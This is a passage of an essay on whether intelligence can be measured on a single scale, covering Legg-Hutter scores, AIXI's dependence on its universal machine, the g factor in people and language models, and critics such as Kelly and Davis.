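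The conditions about time and data also leave out most of what people mean by intelligence. Two systems could both learn anything in theory, even if one needs an afternoon and the other needs longer than the universe has existed. For example, a learner might try every possible program in order of length until it finds one that works. If the right program is 100 bits long, this could take about $10^{30}$ attempts, or 40 trillion years at a billion attempts per second. In other cases, only more data helps. When all the possibilities for the last two mushrooms are equally likely, no amount of time or memory improves the learner's prediction, and it has to wait for data from someone eating them.

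### LeCun's alternative to AGI

LeCun and three co-authors responded in February 2026 in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They deny that they are confusing generality with universality, and they think people are neither universal nor general in Hassabis's sense. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they consider far from obvious, its memory, time and attention are limited. They add that Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the best chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards.

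They examine several popular definitions of AGI and reject them all. Hassabis has defined AGI as a system that can do nearly any cognitive task a person can, and they object that a list of human tasks isn't general. They reject Chollet's definition because he accepts that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense, which they consider a contradiction in terms. They reject the Legg-Hutter definition as unachievable, since no finite system can be strong in every computable environment.

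In place of AGI, they propose superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI), which can learn to outperform people at any task people can do and also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure it by how fast it learns. This avoids testing every skill separately and makes learning speed explicit, which Hassabis's definition does not.

Their case for specialization is less convincing. They cite the no-free-lunch theorems, then restate them as the claim that a system dividing finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each. The theorems don't mention energy, so this is a separate argument. The energy argument also assumes that the tasks have nothing in common. If a system can use what it learns about one task in many others, it doesn't have to divide its effort equally, and the experiments by Goldblum and colleagues suggest that real tasks do share structure.

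Goldfeder and colleagues also give practical evidence for specialization. AlphaFold, which DeepMind built to predict the shapes of proteins, greatly improved on earlier methods, and training one network on several tasks can make it worse at some of them. They conclude that the AI that folds proteins should not be the one that folds laundry. But they allow that a combined system might match the specialists if it sent each task to the right specialized part. Legg and Hutter would count such a system as a single agent, because their definition ignores how an agent works inside. The evidence is therefore more relevant to how engineers should build a general system than to whether one can exist.

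SAI also depends on a choice of tasks. The definition covers tasks outside the human range only if they have "utility", which Goldfeder and colleagues deliberately leave undefined. They mention economic value and social agreement as candidates and consider the choice largely irrelevant to their argument. But it matters when comparing two systems. Suppose one system learns a new language in an hour and a new surgical technique in a hundred hours, while the other takes ten hours for the language and twenty for the technique. Which one adapts faster overall depends on how much weight each task is given.

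### Simplicity depends on the programming language

Legg and Hutter hoped to avoid choosing tasks by weighting environments by their simplicity. But an environment's simplicity depends on the programming language used to describe it, or more exactly on the universal Turing machine.

In the earlier example, agent P beat agent Q by 0.475 to 0.25 when environment A took 1 bit and environment B took 3. Suppose another machine swaps these lengths, so that A takes 3 bits and B takes 1.

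| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Agent P earns | Agent Q earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| B | 1 bit | 1/2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

P now scores $0.125 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.2125$, and Q scores $0.125 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4375$. The ranking reverses, although neither agent has changed its behavior.

A machine that favors a particular environment is easy to design. One way is to take the original machine, let the one-bit program 0 stand for B, and put a 1 in front of every old program. The new machine can still run everything the old one could, though each old program is one bit longer. A now takes 2 bits and B takes 1, so Q scores higher, 0.475 to 0.325.

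Switching universal machines can greatly change an environment's weight, even though it changes the environment's complexity by only a bounded amount. One universal machine can run another's programs if it first reads a translator, called a compiler, so switching machines changes the complexity of anything by at most the compiler's length. Because of this result, the invariance theorem, theorists often treat the choice of machine as unimportant. If the compiler is 200 bits long and an object's complexity is a million bits, the difference is at most 0.02 percent. But each added bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so adding 200 bits divides the weight by $2^{200}$, a number with 61 digits. A length of 200 bits is a reasonable guess, since Lattimore and Hutter put the constants in one of their own theorems, which come from short conversion programs, at about 100 to 500 bits.

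The choice of machine matters less for a system that only makes predictions. If the system predicts a computable sequence and is given the right answer after each prediction, changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of mistakes, however long the sequence is. A system that chooses actions has no such guarantee, because it receives only the results of the actions it takes.

### How a perfect agent can fail

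*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much harm the wrong universal machine can do. Its results, which Leike and Hutter describe as "entirely negative", concern AIXI, the agent with the highest possible Legg-Hutter score. AIXI's starting weights, called its prior, depend on the choice of universal machine.

Their first rigged prior makes all of AIXI's actions equally good. Suppose AIXI runs for 1,000 turns and chooses between two actions on each turn. The rigged machine reads the first 1,000 bits of every program as a secret key, which determines on which turns to swap the two actions. All keys are equally likely, so every sequence of actions has the same expected reward. Any behavior is then optimal, and AIXI's choices depend only on how it breaks ties. Leike and Hutter consider this machine unnatural because even its shortest program is longer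 than 1,000 bits. The machine also stops working as intended if AIXI runs for more than 1,000 turns.

Leike and Hutter's second prior, which they call dogmatic, makes AIXI follow any computable strategy they choose. It gives a large weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as AIXI follows the strategy. If AIXI departs from it even once, the reward is zero forever, which they call hell.

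In one version of Leike and Hutter's construction, AIXI gives the threatening environment a weight of 10/11 and the normal possibilities a combined weight of 1/11. AIXI can then expect at most 1/11, or about 0.09, from disobeying, so it obeys if it expects more than 0.1 from following the strategy. The threatening environment looks exactly like the normal ones until AIXI disobeys, so AIXI learns nothing about the threat by obeying, and the weights never change. Leike and Hutter give the example of a strategy that correctly predicts only every third bit of a sequence. AIXI will stick to it and get a third of the bits right, although it could get half right by tossing a coin.

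These priors undermine the Legg-Hutter score in several ways. If someone builds AIXI using one machine and scores it using another, the result can be almost as low as any agent can get. An examiner can also rig the test without changing AIXI. Suppose 99.9 percent of the weight goes to an environment in which the first action determines the total reward, and AIXI's first action is the wrong one. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. For any computable strategy, including doing nothing, some machine gives a score very close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective" and that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, though they think AIXI may still serve as a gold standard. Eight years earlier, Legg and Hutter had recommended the score as a single absolute scale.

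A partial order requires no weights, but Leike and Hutter prove that no agent ranks above any other in a partial order over all computable environments. Suppose two agents act alike for 49 turns and then choose differently. Some computable environment gives full reward forever after the first agent's choice and nothing after the other's, and another does the reverse. Each agent therefore beats the other somewhere, even if one is AIXI and the other does nothing. Similarly, if "all intellectual activities" in Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine included every computable environment, no machine could surpass a person at all of them, so his definition has to cover fewer activities.

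These results show that bad machines exist, but not that ordinary programming languages would rank real agents very differently. The practical test by Legg and Veness can't settle whether they would, because it used only one language.

Leike and Hutter attribute AIXI's failures to a lack of exploration. BayesExp, an agent Tor Lattimore proposed in 2013, explores more, and its average performance approaches the best possible from its current situation, whichever universal machine it uses. But it takes actions that, by its own estimate, are probably very harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet this performance standard by falling into a trap, where so little reward is available that it is easy to do as well as possible.

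### Is software intelligent on its own?

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, thinks Leike and Hutter's result points to a more general mistake. A program does nothing until something interprets it, and the same file might play chess on one computer and crash on another. Bennett writes this as $f_3(f_2(f_1))$, where $f_1$ is the software, $f_2$ is whatever interprets it and $f_3$ is the world in which the interpreted software acts. Performance depends on all three, so he considers any claim about the intelligence of $f_1$ alone subjective, including the claim that it is superintelligent.

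Bennett calls the mistake computational dualism, after Descartes, who believed that the mind was a separate substance that acted on the body through the pineal gland. He thinks AI researchers treat software in much the same way, as a mind that exists apart from its hardware, when it is only a state of that hardware.

The argument depends on a loose analogy, as Bennett partly acknowledges. In Leike and Hutter's theorems, the universal machine determines the prior probability AIXI assigns to each possible world. It is not the hardware that runs AIXI, and AIXI could have a dogmatic prior on any hardware. An examiner can also test a program and a computer together. Legg and Hutter define an agent by its behavior, which already includes the effects of its hardware. Bennett has a good case that program code has no fixed intelligence by itself, but most forecasts of superintelligence concern working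 machines.

Bennett also proposes an alternative he considers objective. He treats mind, body and environment as one system and describes it with a limited vocabulary of statements that can be true or false. A task consists of inputs and their correct outputs. Of the rules that fit the examples, a learner should choose the one that excludes the least, which Bennett calls the weakest. He argues that no other way of choosing rules generalizes better from limited examples, and he treats this as an upper bound on intelligence. He expects real AGI to be safer and more limited than the theories suggest.

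However, this bound applies only within a fixed vocabulary, and it assumes that all tasks in that vocabulary are equally likely. Bennett defends equal weights by arguing that nothing in the environment makes one goal more likely than another. He constructs his tasks differently from the labelings in the no-free-lunch theorems, so some rules can outperform others, but equal weights are still a choice about which tasks count. He could reply that the hardware fixes the vocabulary, while nothing in nature fixes the choice of universal Turing machine. That would make the bound a fact about a particular machine, but it wouldn't give a common scale for machines with different vocabularies.

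### Ways to settle the choice

One response is to allow only natural or simple universal machines, which would exclude the strangest examples, but "natural" is hard to define. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to derive a definition from the machines themselves. His idea resembles a random walk from machine to machine in which moves that need only a short compiler are more likely. If the walk settled into a stable pattern, the machines it visited most often would count as natural. Müller found that no stable pattern exists.

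Another proposal is to choose a reference machine and accept only machines with short compilers to and from it. Leike and Hutter point out that somebody then has to choose the reference machine. The rule also might not exclude dogmatic priors. In the version with a threshold of 0.1, the rigged machine needs only 4 extra bits to run the original machine's programs. The compiler in the other direction has to include a description of the strategy, but this can be very short if the strategy is, for example, to do nothing. Someone could still choose a widely used programming language and accept its quirks. The resulting score would be precise, but to claim that it was free of human choices, one would have to show that other reasonable languages give similar rankings.

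Fixing a set of problems that people care about may be more practical. The no-free-lunch theorems then matter little, because such a set leaves out the endless random problems, and examiners can assign the weights directly without a universal machine. Most working definitions of AGI do something like this, and so does SAI with its condition about utility. But the measure then no longer offers a neutral way to compare a person with an octopus or an alien. The list also goes out of date. Goldfeder and colleagues criticize OpenAI's definition of AGI, which refers to most economically valuable work, because testing it would require an ever-growing set of tasks. A list from before the internet would not include web programming, and a superintelligence might create fields that nobody today can name.

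A third option is to accept that intelligence is relative, just as learning theorists accept that their guarantees about learning methods are. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) distinguishes a method from its model, the set of patterns the method considers. Theorists can prove that a method will do well relative to any model it is given, but for every model there are situations in which the method does badly. The guarantee is still useful to anyone with good reason to trust the model.

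A relative measure of intelligence would likewise allow exact comparisons once someone had chosen the weights. A forecaster who predicted a machine a thousand times as intelligent as a person would therefore have to name the weights too. Two forecasters with different weights could disagree about which of two machines was smarter without either being wrong. In the example, P beats Q if environment A has more weight than B and loses if A has less, so someone who calls P more intelligent is claiming that A matters more than B.

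## Do mental abilities rise and fall together, in people and in AI models?

The choice of weights would matter much less if agents that did well at one task usually did well at the others. Someone who cared only about mathematics would then rank most agents in much the same order as someone who cared only about languages. Human mental abilities are considerably correlated, and psychologists have argued for over a century about why. Researchers have found a similar pattern in AI models, and it is just as hard to interpret.

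### What Spearman found

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, even when the tests look different. A correlation measures the strength of this tendency on a scale from -1 to 1, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between different mental tests at 0.45 to 0.50. Psychologists call this pattern of positive correlations the positive manifold. Researchers have found it in many cultures and have reported something similar in orangutans, dogs and deer.

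Spearman's explanation was that every test draws to some degree on one general ability, which he called $g$. In his model a person's score on test $i$ is

$$z_i = \lambda_i g + e_i$$

The loading $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the test depends on $g$, and $e_i$ covers everything specific to that test, including luck. If the specific parts are uncorrelated with one another, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. A vocabulary test with a loading of 0.8 and a memory test with a loading of 0.5 would correlate at 0.4. Factor analysis works backward from a table of correlations to find the loadings that reproduce it as closely as possible.

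A related method, principal component analysis, looks for the weighted sum of scores that captures as much as possible of the variance, a measure of how much people differ. If $p$ tests all correlate with one another at $r$, the best sum weights them equally, and its share of the total variance is

$$\frac{1 + (p-1)\,r}{p}$$

This gives 10 percent for ten unrelated tests and about 50 percent for ten tests that correlate at 0.45. The second figure is at the top of the 40 to 50 percent range that Ilić and Gignac report for $g$ in people.

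*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews evidence that the resulting score, $g$, predicts job performance, educational attainment and health. Different psychologists have also independently put together sets of tests whose $g$ factors correlate with one another above 0.95.

But a $g$ score places a person relative to the other people who took the tests, as an IQ score does, so it has no true zero and doesn't measure an amount of intelligence. If everyone gained 20 points on every test, the correlations would stay the same. So although $g$ accounts for half of the differences among people, it gives no meaning to the claim that a machine is a hundred times as intelligent as a person.

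### How unrelated abilities can produce g

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that Spearman's pattern can arise without any general ability. Suppose the mind has 1,000 separate, unrelated abilities, and each test draws on 400 of them at random. A person's score on a test is the sum of the abilities it draws on. Two tests will share about 160 abilities, because about 40 percent of the 400 in one test will also be in the other. If all the abilities vary equally from person to person, the correlation between two tests equals the fraction of their abilities that they share, $160/400 = 0.4$. The overlap varies by chance, but about 95 percent of pairs will correlate between 0.36 and 0.44.

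With ten such tests, the first component takes up

$$\frac{1 + 9 \times 0.4}{10} = 0.46$$

or 46 percent of the variance. A psychologist who analyzed these scores would find a $g$ about as strong as the real one. Yet a typical ability plays a part in only four of the ten tests. The chance that a given ability plays a part in all ten is $0.4^{10}$, about one in 10,000, so among 1,000 abilities there is usually not a single one that every test uses.

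Thomson's model can also reproduce much of the evidence that people cite for $g$. Each person's total score on the ten tests correlates at 0.87 with their total on ten new tests made in the same way. With thirty tests in each set, the correlation is 0.95. If a job draws on its own random 400 abilities, performance in it correlates at only 0.4 with any single test but at 0.59 with the total of ten, because the ten tests together cover about 994 of the 1,000 abilities. Agreement between sets of tests and success in predicting job performance are good reasons to use $g$, but they don't show that $g$ is a single ability.

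In 2006 the Dutch psychologist Han van der Maas and his colleagues proposed another explanation, which they called mutualism. On this view, abilities start out unrelated but help one another grow. A child with a large vocabulary follows explanations in arithmetic more easily, and practice at reasoning helps with reading. In the simplest case there are two abilities, each with its own limit, $K_1$ and $K_2$, and each raises the other. Their final levels are

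$$x_1 = K_1 + m x_2, \qquad x_2 = K_2 + m x_1$$

where $m$ is the strength of the help. If the two limits vary independently and by the same amount, the final levels correlate at $2m/(1+m^2)$. With $m = 0.2$ that is 0.38, although the limits themselves are unrelated. With ten abilities, a boost of only 0.07 from each of the other nine is enough to produce a first component with 48 percent of the variance.

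Krakauer distinguishes psychometric $g$, a statistic computed from test scores, from psychological $g$, a single capacity that causes the scores to correlate. Thomson and van der Maas can accept psychometric $g$ and still deny that psychological $g$ exists.

### Gould, Shalizi and the defenders of g

The biologist Stephen Jay Gould made the best-known attack on $g$ in his 1981 book *The Mismeasure of Man*. He accused psychologists of reification, which means treating a mathematical abstraction as a thing in people's heads. He argued that factor analysis does not give a unique answer. A researcher can rotate the factors without losing information, much as a surveyor can turn the grid on a map without moving any towns. One rotation gives a large general factor and some small ones. Another, which the American psychologist Louis Thurstone preferred, gives separate factors for abilities such as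 verbal, numerical and spatial thinking. Both rotations describe the scores equally well, so Gould concluded that the scores alone could not show $g$ to be real.

Defenders of $g$ replied that Thurstone's factors correlate with one another. Analyzing those correlations yields a general factor again, at a higher level. Arthur Jensen, the American psychologist who did most to defend $g$, also rejected the charge of reification. He regarded $g$ as a hypothetical cause that scientists could test against other evidence, as they do in any field.

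The statistician Cosma Shalizi raised a more basic problem in a 2007 essay, *g, a Statistical Myth*. If all the correlations between tests are positive, a theorem of linear algebra guarantees that every test gets a positive weight in the first component, so the analysis yields a factor that looks general whatever caused the correlations. Psychologists also tend to drop new intelligence tests that don't correlate with existing ones, which helps create the positive correlations.

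The theorem is correct, but the correlations did not have to be positive. Thurstone tried to measure separate abilities, and his tests still correlated. This is a strong reply to the point about how psychologists choose tests. It doesn't rule out Thomson's model, which also predicts positive correlations between almost any two tests. That model is hard to test, because nobody has an independent way to count how many of its abilities a task uses. Mutualism is easier to test. If abilities raise one another during childhood, $g$ should be weak in small children and grow stronger with age, but Gignac found in 2014 that $g$ was about as strong in small children as in adults.

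Shalizi's main point still holds despite these replies. $g$ may well have a single cause, but the factor analysis is not evidence for one.

### The same method applied to AI models

Researchers apply the method to AI by treating each language model as a person and each benchmark, a standard set of test questions, as a mental test. Early results differed on whether there was one factor or several. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues analyzed 29 models on 27 tasks and found an average correlation of 0.56. They concluded that three factors explained the scores best and labeled them comprehension, language modeling (predicting the next word) and reasoning. The sample was small, and the three factors fit the data poorly by the usual standards of social science.

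These three factors correlate with one another at 0.22 to 0.51, so a general factor might lie above them, as one did above Thurstone's. Whether such results count as one ability or three depends partly on the researcher's preference. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a thesis by Kearns (2026), describes a 2024 study in which Yangjun Ruan and colleagues applied principal component analysis to 77 models and 7 benchmarks. The first component accounted for about 80 percent of the variance. The first three components together predicted how models would do on harder tasks better than the models' size or the computing power used to train them.

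Ilić and Gignac studied far more models, starting with 3,862 from a public collection and removing near-copies until 591 remained. They expected to find four abilities that psychologists recognize in people, but a statistical model based on those four failed. Instead they found a strong general factor and a weaker one for knowledge and reading. The average correlation between tests was 0.73 among the AI models, well above the human figure.

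Part of this may come from the choice of tests. Nine of the twelve drew their questions from a single benchmark, and three of those nine correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, so those three were practically the same test. None of the tests measured spatial thinking, short-term memory or speed. Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" rather than intelligence, because the models may have learned the material in training without being good at new problems.

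Later work has mostly found one dominant factor. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) reports such a factor across eight kinds of test in Danish. Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, found in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) that the main component was general capability, which fits the group's practice of combining many benchmarks into a single index. A smaller component distinguished Anthropic's Claude models, which were relatively good at carrying out tasks on a computer and relatively weak at mathematics and vision. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor across ten common benchmarks, each with a loading above 0.76. The paper treats this partly as a fault in current testing, because many benchmarks measure much the same thing.

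| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33, 31 and 17 percent (three factors) |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | About 80 percent |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66 percent |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75 percent |
| Kearns | A large public leaderboard | 19 | 72 percent of the variance the tests share |
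| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90 percent |

The percentages are not strictly comparable, because the researchers used different methods and different numbers of tests. Krakauer's 90 percent comes from only five tests, and the first component would account for 20 percent of the variance even if those tests were completely unrelated.

All these studies also cover only language models. Adding a program that plays superhuman chess but can't read a sentence would weaken the correlations, and so would adding the protein-folding program AlphaFold. The positive manifold was found in a particular population of systems and might not hold in a different one.

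### Is the common factor just size?

Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age. Similarly, larger and newer AI models tend to be better at everything, so a common factor could appear even if the abilities had no connection apart from scale.

To check this, Kearns compared models on 19 language and reasoning tasks, then removed the effect of each model's number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a neural network. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Krakauer removed the effect of release date instead, using published scores for 39 models from 2019 to 2025, 19 of which had results on all five of his main benchmarks. Release date alone explained 47 to 72 percent of the variance in scores, depending on the benchmark. After he removed the trend over time, the first component's share of the variance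 fell from 90 to 77 percent, but it remained dominant.

So size and date account for only part of the common factor, but they are crude measures of scale. Two models with the same number of parameters can differ greatly in how long they trained and in the amount and quality of their training data. Better measures of scale might account for more of the factor.

Kearns argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies mainly reflects model size. In his own data, one factor explains 72 percent of the shared variance. When he builds a statistical model in which size affects the abilities directly, he instead finds three factors, which explain 41, 36 and 14 percent. But this statistical model also rescales the scores to allow for lucky guesses and for the ceiling at 100 percent. When he rescales the scores but leaves size out, the three factors explain 41, 37 and 14 percent. The split therefore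 seems to come from the rescaling, with little contribution from size.

Rescaling changes the gaps between models on each test but not their order, and that was enough to turn one dominant factor into two large ones. If benchmark scores show only order, they can't establish how many abilities AI models have, because the number of factors depends on a choice of scale that the scores can't settle.

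Forecasters may not mind if the common factor turns out to be scale. If more computing power improves every ability at once, a single number is a convenient summary of progress. A commenter on the LessWrong post *contra alexander on the bitter lesson and iq* suggests that raw computation may be something like the $g$ of AI systems. But $g$ would then describe what goes into a model more than any capacity the model has, and it would remain the dominant factor only while developers use their computing power in similar ways.

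Krakauer thinks this has begun to change. His first component accounted for 92 percent of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, when most developers were building ever larger versions of similar designs. It accounted for 77 percent among models from the next six months, when designs began to diverge. However, each group contains only seven models. Later models seemed to show a second factor that separated mathematics and science from recall, but there were too few of them to confirm it.

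After removing the general factor, he also finds that seven of the ten remaining correlations are negative, with an average of -0.24, and he concludes that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. But the average is not evidence of a trade-off. His five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the general factor, so once it is removed, each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero. Any five quantities that add up to zero and vary equally have an average correlation of exactly -0.25, even if they are pure noise. The individual pairs are more informative. Hard mathematics and hard science still correlate at 0.59, while school arithmetic and hard science correlate at -0.80. With only 19 models, these figures are uncertain too.

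Even a factor that survived every such check would only describe differences between models. It would not show that any one model has a single faculty of intelligence. Similarly, a factor analysis of cars would find a general factor of quality, because expensive cars tend to have better brakes, seats and engines than cheap ones. But no single part of a car produces its overall quality, and improving the brakes does not improve the seats.

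Some evidence suggests that AI models resemble cars in this respect. Burnell and colleagues found that instruction tuning, further training that teaches a model to follow requests, was associated with better reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse next-word prediction (-0.50). The study compared different models, so it doesn't prove that the tuning caused either difference. If it did, developers can raise one ability while lowering another, even though the two have a weak positive correlation across models. The LessWrong post argues that AI models consist of several distinct functions, so we need to break up the concept of intelligence when we apply it to them.

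### Whose idea of intelligence?

Other critics accept that abilities may correlate but deny that statistics can determine what intelligence is. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue that intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Health is another example. When we call someone healthy, we report facts about their body and also judge that they are in a good state. Likewise, they argue, anyone who defines intelligence has to decide which kinds of behavior are desirable, and people with different values can reasonably decide differently.

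Blili-Hamelin and colleagues apply this first to $g$. They repeat the point that factor analysis cannot rule out other causes, and extend it to attempts to find a $g$ in AI. They also describe a worry about circularity that goes back to 1923, when the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote that intelligence is what the tests test. Critics have also called the tests racist, because teachers' expectations and the fear of confirming a stereotype affect some groups' scores more than others', and ableist, because standard tests ignore what disabled people can do in an ordinary social setting. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that treating $g$ only as shorthand for correlated scores may answer the points about causes and circularity.

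Definitions of AGI contain similar choices. The entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman has proposed testing whether a machine can turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, suggested testing whether a machine can go into an average American home and make coffee. A system with no body could pass the first test but would fail the second. Choosing between the tests means judging which kind of work matters, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want that judgment to be made openly and democratically, not presented as a technical decision.

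They are right that nobody can determine from the data which tasks are relevant, but not every comparison of intelligence is a matter of opinion. A cost-of-living index also depends on a choice of values, since somebody has to decide whose shopping to count, but the prices are facts. Similarly, once people have agreed on the tasks, whether a machine can do them is a fact. The choice also matters less when the candidate tasks correlate. Suppose ten tests correlate at 0.45, and one examiner counts only the first five while another counts only the rest. Their total scores will still correlate at 0.80. If the tests correlate at 0.73, as Ilić and Gignac found among AI models, the totals will correlate at 0.93. But making coffee and managing money may not correlate among machines, so the choice of values makes a real difference there.

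### Measuring generality instead

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would drop intelligence from the testing of AI altogether. They separate three assumptions that people often make together. Generality is the aim of building systems that do well on many tasks. Stability is the assumption that a fixed set of tasks can represent intelligence. Realism is the assumption that one underlying property explains success on all of them. They think only generality is needed, and they define it as average performance:

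$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}\left[f_M(t)\right]$$

Here $f_M(t)$ is how well model $M$ does on task $t$, from 0 to 1, and $Q$ gives the probability of each task. The formula doesn't refer to a hidden ability, so generality doesn't depend on settling the dispute about $g$. They also point out that puzzle benchmarks intended to measure intelligence poorly predict which models people prefer in practice. For example, a model that does better on Chollet's ARC does not necessarily do better on LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers.

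This avoids Shalizi's objection, but it brings back the problem of weights. $Q$ has the same role as the problem probabilities in Wolpert's theorem and the $2^{-K}$ weights in the Legg-Hutter score. Dhar and colleagues ask only for a diverse and representative sample of tasks, but people can disagree about what the sample should represent.

They recognize that an average can hide a lot. Two models may have the same average although one fails only the hardest tasks and the other fails some trivial ones. They therefore add a second measure, which depends on how a model's success rate $\psi$ changes with the difficulty $h$ of the task:

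$$S^2 = \int_0^\infty (h - \bar{h})^2\, \psi(h)\, dh, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{1}{S}$$

The average difficulty $\bar{h}$ gives more weight to levels at which the model succeeds more often. If the model's successes lie close together on the difficulty scale, the spread $S$ is small and the generality $\Gamma$ is high. The measure is meant to give a high score to a model that succeeds at everything up to some level of difficulty and fails at everything above it.

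However, $\Gamma$ is a poor measure of progress because it can fall as models become more capable. Suppose one model solves only tasks up to difficulty 10, while another solves every task up to difficulty 20. The second model is more capable, but its successes are more spread out, so its $\Gamma$ is 0.04 while the first model's is 0.11. At best, $\Gamma$ could accompany a separate measure of capability. It also requires ranking all tasks on a single scale of difficulty, which may be no easier to justify than ranking minds by intelligence, because difficulty depends on who is attempting the task. For example, multiplying two 50-digit numbers is very hard for a person but trivial for a small computer.

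### Is intelligence any worse than strength?

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks skeptics ask too much of the word "intelligence". In Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), he argues that ordinary concepts are bundles of useful correlations. His main example is strength. Saying that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than a grandmother means that he would beat her at boxing, wrestling, lifting weights and so on. These abilities go together well enough that one word can cover them all, without anyone having to believe in an essence of strength. In the same way, Einstein is more intelligent than a toddler because he is better at arithmetic, riddles, reading and much else.

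He points out that scores on the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, an American college entrance test, correlate at 0.72, while the grip strength of people's two hands correlates at 0.76. If the second correlation is high enough to justify a concept of strength, he sees no reason why the first shouldn't justify a concept of intelligence. The comparison is slightly too favorable to intelligence, because squeezing with the left hand and with the right are nearly the same task, whereas people also use "strength" for lifting, pushing and carrying. The average correlation of 0.45 to 0.50 across many mental tests is a fairer figure, though the concept doesn't depend on the exact number.

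This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that talking about intelligence requires a single faculty in the brain. Alexander's argument works just as well with Thomson's 1,000 abilities as with Spearman's $g$. He also says what would prove him wrong. If arm strength, grip strength and success in fights turned out to be unrelated, he thinks people could fairly give up the word "strength". The factor studies amount to the same test for the intelligence of AI models, and language models have passed it so far.

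Alexander concedes that there is no objective answer to whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger, or whether Einstein was smarter than Beethoven. Loose correlations between abilities can rank minds that are far apart, but often can't rank close rivals. Like $g$, they provide no unit of intelligence. They also describe only minds that exist now, and a superintelligence might have a mix of abilities unlike any person's or current model's.

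He thinks his loose concept is enough to make the idea of an intelligence explosion coherent, though he doesn't claim that one will happen. Suppose someone locks steroids in a box with a very tight lid. Anyone strong enough to open the box can take the steroids and become stronger still. He thinks people have already done something similar with intelligence by inventing writing and adding iodine to their diet, and that AI systems could do it again by designing better computer chips. The example shows that a feedback loop doesn't require strength to have an essence. But opening the lid takes a strong grip, so a person with powerful legs and weak hands would never get the steroids.

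## Can a machine be superhuman if intelligence has many dimensions?

Under Alexander's loose concept of intelligence, Einstein ranks above a toddler because he is better at nearly everything. Kevin Kelly doubts that any machine will ever surpass people that broadly. In his essay for The Technium, he calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept because intelligence is not a single dimension.

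Kelly thinks the usual picture of intelligence as a ladder is wrong, as is the picture of evolution as a ladder from fish to reptiles, then mammals, then people. He argues that every living species has come through the same three billion years of successful reproduction, so a cockroach is as highly evolved as a person. If intelligence had a ladder, scientists should be able to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus on it, but they have no measurement that would do so. According to Kelly, a squirrel can remember for years where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, though squirrels are dim in most other ways.

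Machines' abilities are uneven too. A calculator beats everyone at arithmetic, and a search engine stores more text than anyone could read. Kelly expects engineers to invent ways of thinking that no animal has, much as they invented the propeller, which no bird uses. He would call the resulting minds different from ours, though people will want to call them smarter.

Kelly also predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better", which fits badly with the charge that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. The prediction makes sense only if we know what it would mean for one entity to do everything better than people, and that is an obvious meaning for "smarter than humans". His real disagreement with the forecasters is about whether such an entity will exist.

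He thinks it won't mainly because engineers always face trade-offs, so a machine that does everything can't match machines that each do one thing. But this assumes the machines have equal computing power. Suppose there are ten tasks, and performance depends on the computing power a machine devotes to each. A general machine with 100 units can give each task 10, so it loses to a specialist that devotes 100 units to one task. A general machine with 1,000 units can give each task 100 and tie with all ten specialists. The argument also compares the general machine with specialized programs, but a superhuman machine only has to beat people, and it could do that at every task while losing to some specialized program at each one.

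Kelly also cites the fact that after 200 years of industry, no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. But few customers have wanted one machine that runs, lifts and threads needles, because separate machines do those jobs more cheaply, whereas AI developers are trying to build general systems.

### Davis's objection to Bostrom

In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, Ernest Davis (2014) makes the narrower complaint that Bostrom assumes intelligence has a "well-defined, one-dimensional value". Davis expects Bostrom to call this a harmless simplification, but argues that parts of Bostrom's argument become much weaker without it, especially the expectation that AI will pass quickly from the human level to far beyond it.

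Davis's example is a claim Bostrom takes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that the gap between Einstein and the village idiot is tiny next to the gap between a person and a mouse. Davis agrees, but he doesn't think it follows that engineers will cross the smaller gap sooner. Einstein's abilities are so rare that scientists know less about them than about the abilities everyone shares, so the smaller gap could still take a long time to cross.

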